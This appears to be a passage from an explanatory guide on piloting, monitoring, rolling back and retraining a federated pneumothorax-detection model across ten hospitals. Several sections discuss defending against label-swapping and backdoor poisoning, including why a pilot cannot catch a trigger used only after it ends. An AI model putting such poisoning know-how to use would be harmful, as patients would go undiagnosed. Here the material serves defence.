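The averages are almost equal, but large and small hospitals had opposite results. The three largest datasets, from Spain, Korea and Germany, had between 774 and 1,640 patients, and the local model clearly beat the federated one on all three. Hospitals with fewer than 200 patients did better with a federated model, but gained almost nothing by helping to train it. Local training became the best choice at about 250 patients.

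That threshold does not apply to X-rays. The prostate model has only eight coefficients and an intercept, so a few hundred patients are enough to fit it, whereas an image model has far more parameters and normally needs much more data. The study also simulated the federation and covered only one disease. But any hospital can check the study's main lesson, that a federation can make the model worse for a large hospital's own patients.

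Local models did worse on other hospitals' patients, with an AUC on average 0.041 lower than that of the federated model trained without the tested hospital's data. A hospital that expects new kinds of patients may prefer the global model even if the two perform equally well today.

To compare the two models fairly, the hospital sets their thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate, then counts the cases that only one model gets right. Suppose that out of 100 pneumothoraces, only the local model finds six and only the global model finds four. A difference that small is probably chance. If the counts were 12 and two, chance would produce such a lopsided result only about 1% of the time, and the hospital would have good reason to keep its own model.

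The local model is useful even if it performs worse than the global model, because other hospitals' errors can't affect it. If the two models suddenly disagree more often after an update, the new global model may be damaged. The local model might also expose a backdoor planted elsewhere, since it would still flag a pneumothorax that the trigger hides from the global model.

### The supervised pilot

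A silent trial can't show how people react to the flags. *TRIAGE*, a paper on evaluating medical AI, distinguishes silent testing, which can detect changes in the data or in calibration, from testing in use, which shows whether the model changes decisions and outcomes. Few products have been tested in use. A University of Toronto study found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

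The model passes the pilot only if radiologists read X-rays with pneumothorax sooner than they did before. The silent trial provides the baseline, but a new radiologist or a quiet summer could also change reading times. A better design switches the flags on and off in randomly chosen weeks. The hospital would then see about 50 pneumothoraces in weeks with flags and 50 in weeks without, in the same season and with the same staff.

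The team should report reading times separately for the pneumothoraces that the model misses, because flagged X-rays move ahead of them in the reading queue. The model will miss about ten of the 100 cases, so someone can review each one.

Radiologists may also become less careful with X-rays that have no flag, which is a form of automation bias. Ten misses are too few to measure this. The team can instead give radiologists 200 stored X-rays with flags, some deliberately wrong, and count how often they follow a wrong one. If the pilot causes few problems, a second hospital with different scanners and fewer staff would be a more demanding test than three more months at the first.

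Some events should stop the pilot at once, such as a result under the wrong patient's name or serious harm traced to the model. The team also needs a numerical limit on misses. It could divide the confirmed pneumothoraces into blocks of 20, each taking about 18 days to collect, and stop the pilot if the model misses six or more in one block.

| True sensitivity | Chance of stopping after one block |
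|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 60% | 87% |

Over the five blocks of the pilot, a sound model would have about a 5% chance of being stopped by mistake. A mistaken stop does little harm, because it only hides the flags and returns the reading list to its normal order. The model keeps running silently, which helps the team find out what happened.

### What a short pilot can't find

The pilot hospital takes about 5,000 X-rays in three months. If an unusual form of pneumothorax appears in one X-ray in 5,000, the pilot will include one case on average, with a 37% chance of including none. A model that misses every such case could therefore easily finish the pilot without this failure occurring.

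Pooling the silent trials helps only a little. The ten hospitals together would see about ten cases, and even if the model found all ten, its true miss rate could still be 26%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The archive search in phase 4 provides better evidence because it can collect hundreds of cases.

Even with a million X-rays, a pilot can't detect a backdoor if the attacker waits until the pilot is over to use the trigger. The hospitals have to rely on their control of the training data and updates, and keep checking whether the X-rays that the model misses share a feature.

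### Expanding to the other hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic sepsis score. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an external validation at a large academic centre in which the score missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Deploying a model to two or three hospitals at a time limits how many patients such a failure can affect. It also allows comparison with hospitals that do not yet receive the alerts.

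Supervision decreases after the pilot, so the hospitals need warnings that work without a radiologist checking every case. The correct diagnoses needed to check the model can arrive late, and *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI after deployment, gives a delay of 3 to 14 days for sepsis. It also describes models that still ranked patients well after their predicted risks had become wrong.

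Hospitals can count flags immediately. At the rates in the test plan, a hospital gets about 26 flags a week, and counts above 41 or below 12 should occur by chance only once or twice a year across all ten hospitals. A fault like the one in Toronto, which made the model flag everything, would produce 385 flags a week and be obvious in a day. But if the model missed every pneumothorax and kept its false alarms, the count would drop only to about 19, which is within the normal range, so the hospitals still need monthly sensitivity checks.

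Published guidance gives little help with such limits. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, reports that action thresholds, how often to check them and who is responsible remain poorly specified. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 studies of what happens to clinical AI after development, and concluded that monitoring was more useful when it led to a defined corrective step. The team should therefore write down who acts and what they do next to each limit.

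### Version records and rollback

To withdraw a model quickly, the hospitals need an older version that they trust. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, released a deployment guide for federated learning in July 2026 (GovTech Singapore, *Credits and Version History*, 2026). The guide covers keeping and restoring models in detail, though it is not specific to medicine and does not include a silent clinical trial among its stages.

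GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* recommends recording each model version's code, training settings, combining rule, privacy settings, participating sites and results at each site. A hospital should also record the alert threshold, preprocessing software and file format, because the Toronto trial showed that the right model can be useless if it is given the wrong files.

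GovTech Singapore's *Appendices* sets out the guide's procedure for a serious incident. Staff first pause the affected training or use of the model. They then preserve the logs and models, identify the affected sites and versions, and block access where necessary. They notify the people responsible, restore an approved version, and document the cause before anyone resumes work. Investigators need the faulty model, so the rule of deleting corrupted models applies only to the simulation.

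Hospitals should change two details. The guide puts "degraded performance" in the third of its four severity levels, which staff investigate during support hours. The phrase may refer to slow software, but a hospital should state that a fall in sensitivity belongs in a more severe level. GovTech Singapore's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations* also accepts a rollback procedure that the team has scheduled for testing but not yet tested. A hospital should test the procedure before the pilot, because an untested rollback may fail when patients depend on it.

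The guide also describes a rollback as restoring the previous approved version, but that version may be too recent. If the hospitals release versions in January, April and July, and discover in August that an export script broke in February, they have to return to January's version. They should first check it on recent X-rays, because a hospital may have bought a new scanner since January. During that check, they can switch off the flags or use their local models.

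A rollback protects only future patients, so the hospitals should also run the restored model on the X-rays that the faulty versions scored, and review those where the scores disagree. Radiologists have already read these X-rays, so the review is mainly to find patients whose diagnosis came too late.

### Finding the site that caused the damage

If the coordinator has kept each hospital's updates, investigators can look for the round in which one hospital's updates changed. Under secure aggregation, the coordinator has only the sums of the updates, so investigators need another method.

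Each hospital's local model can be tested at every other hospital, as Kazlouski and colleagues did. With ten hospitals, this gives 100 scores, including each model's score on its own hospital's data. Suppose sound models have an AUC of about 0.9, and one hospital has swapped all its labels. Its model ranks patients backwards and scores about 0.1 at the other nine, and their models score about 0.1 on its data. Of the scores involving that hospital, only its own model's score on its own data seems normal. A specialist hospital's scores might also be lower, but they should not be reversed. If only one scanner's labels are wrong, the pattern is weaker, and the hospital has to split its results by scanner.

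Investigators can also retrain the global model, leaving out one hospital at a time. In the Finnish study, one American dataset produced a poor local model, and the federated model trained without it had an AUC of 0.844, better than the model trained with it. Kazlouski and colleagues suspect a problem with data quality or some other factor they did not measure. The difference was small, so it justifies inspecting the data but does not prove a fault. Testing all ten hospitals this way requires ten training runs, which take about a week if each run has 50 rounds of 20 minutes.

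Neither method is likely to find a backdoor, because a backdoor hardly changes a model's ordinary scores. Investigators first have to work out the trigger from the X-rays the model missed. Each hospital can then search its own training images for the same mark.

### Retraining and unlearning

The most reliable repair is to retrain the model from scratch without the faulty records, which takes about 17 hours in the example. If the team knows the fault began in round 30, it can restart from the model saved after round 29. A federation that trains one round a month can't retrain so quickly, so its team will be more tempted to take shortcuts.

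Federated unlearning removes one site's influence from a finished model without full retraining. Subtracting the updates the site sent, which is the obvious method, can make the model worse. Suppose one parameter starts at 0. A value of 1 best fits the data at nine hospitals, and −4 best fits the faulty data at the tenth. In every round, each hospital moves the parameter halfway to the value that best fits its data, and the coordinator averages the results.

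After 20 rounds, the parameter has settled at 0.5, when it should be 1. The tenth hospital's weighted updates add up to about −4.45, so subtracting them gives

0.5 + 4.45 = 4.95

This is much further from 1 than the damaged value was. In each round, the other nine hospitals partly corrected the tenth hospital's push, and those corrections are still in the model after the subtraction.

Continuing to train with the nine sound hospitals works better here than subtraction. The parameter moves from 0.5 to 0.75 in one round and passes 0.98 after five. Subtraction does remove a backdoor, but further training leaves it in place because the other hospitals send almost no update for the parameter that responds to the trigger.

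A large network uses the same parameters for both purposes, so neither shortcut is safe by itself. Secure aggregation also makes subtraction impossible unless the hospital has kept copies of its own updates and shares them. The only convincing check is to compare the result with a model retrained without the site, and a team that can retrain the model might as well use that one. Unlearning is therefore most useful as a temporary measure, once the team has tested it on faults planted in the simulation.

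### Which tests to repeat

GovTech Singapore's *Operations monitoring* requires retraining to follow the same discipline as the first training run, including a comparison with the previous model. The tests for the pneumothorax model depend on what has changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New global model from the same hospitals and software | Scores at every hospital, rare cases, altered X-rays and a silent run |
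| A hospital joins or leaves | All of these, planted faults with the new weights, and a full silent trial at a new hospital |
| New preprocessing or file format | Scores on files taken from the live route, altered X-rays, the overload test and a silent run |
| New combining rule or defence | Everything from phase 1 |

The silent run can be shorter than the first silent trial if the old and new models score the same X-rays. Radiologists then review mainly the X-rays on which the models disagree, plus a small sample of the rest. In one month, the ten hospitals see about 330 pneumothoraces. If the new model misses 25 that the old one finds, and finds only five that the old one misses, the team has enough evidence to reject it.

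A federation that releases a new model every month would constantly be doing silent runs. It can train as often as it likes but limit releases to two a year, except for urgent repairs. During an urgent repair, hospitals can hide the flags until the repaired model completes its silent run, because radiologists still read every X-ray.
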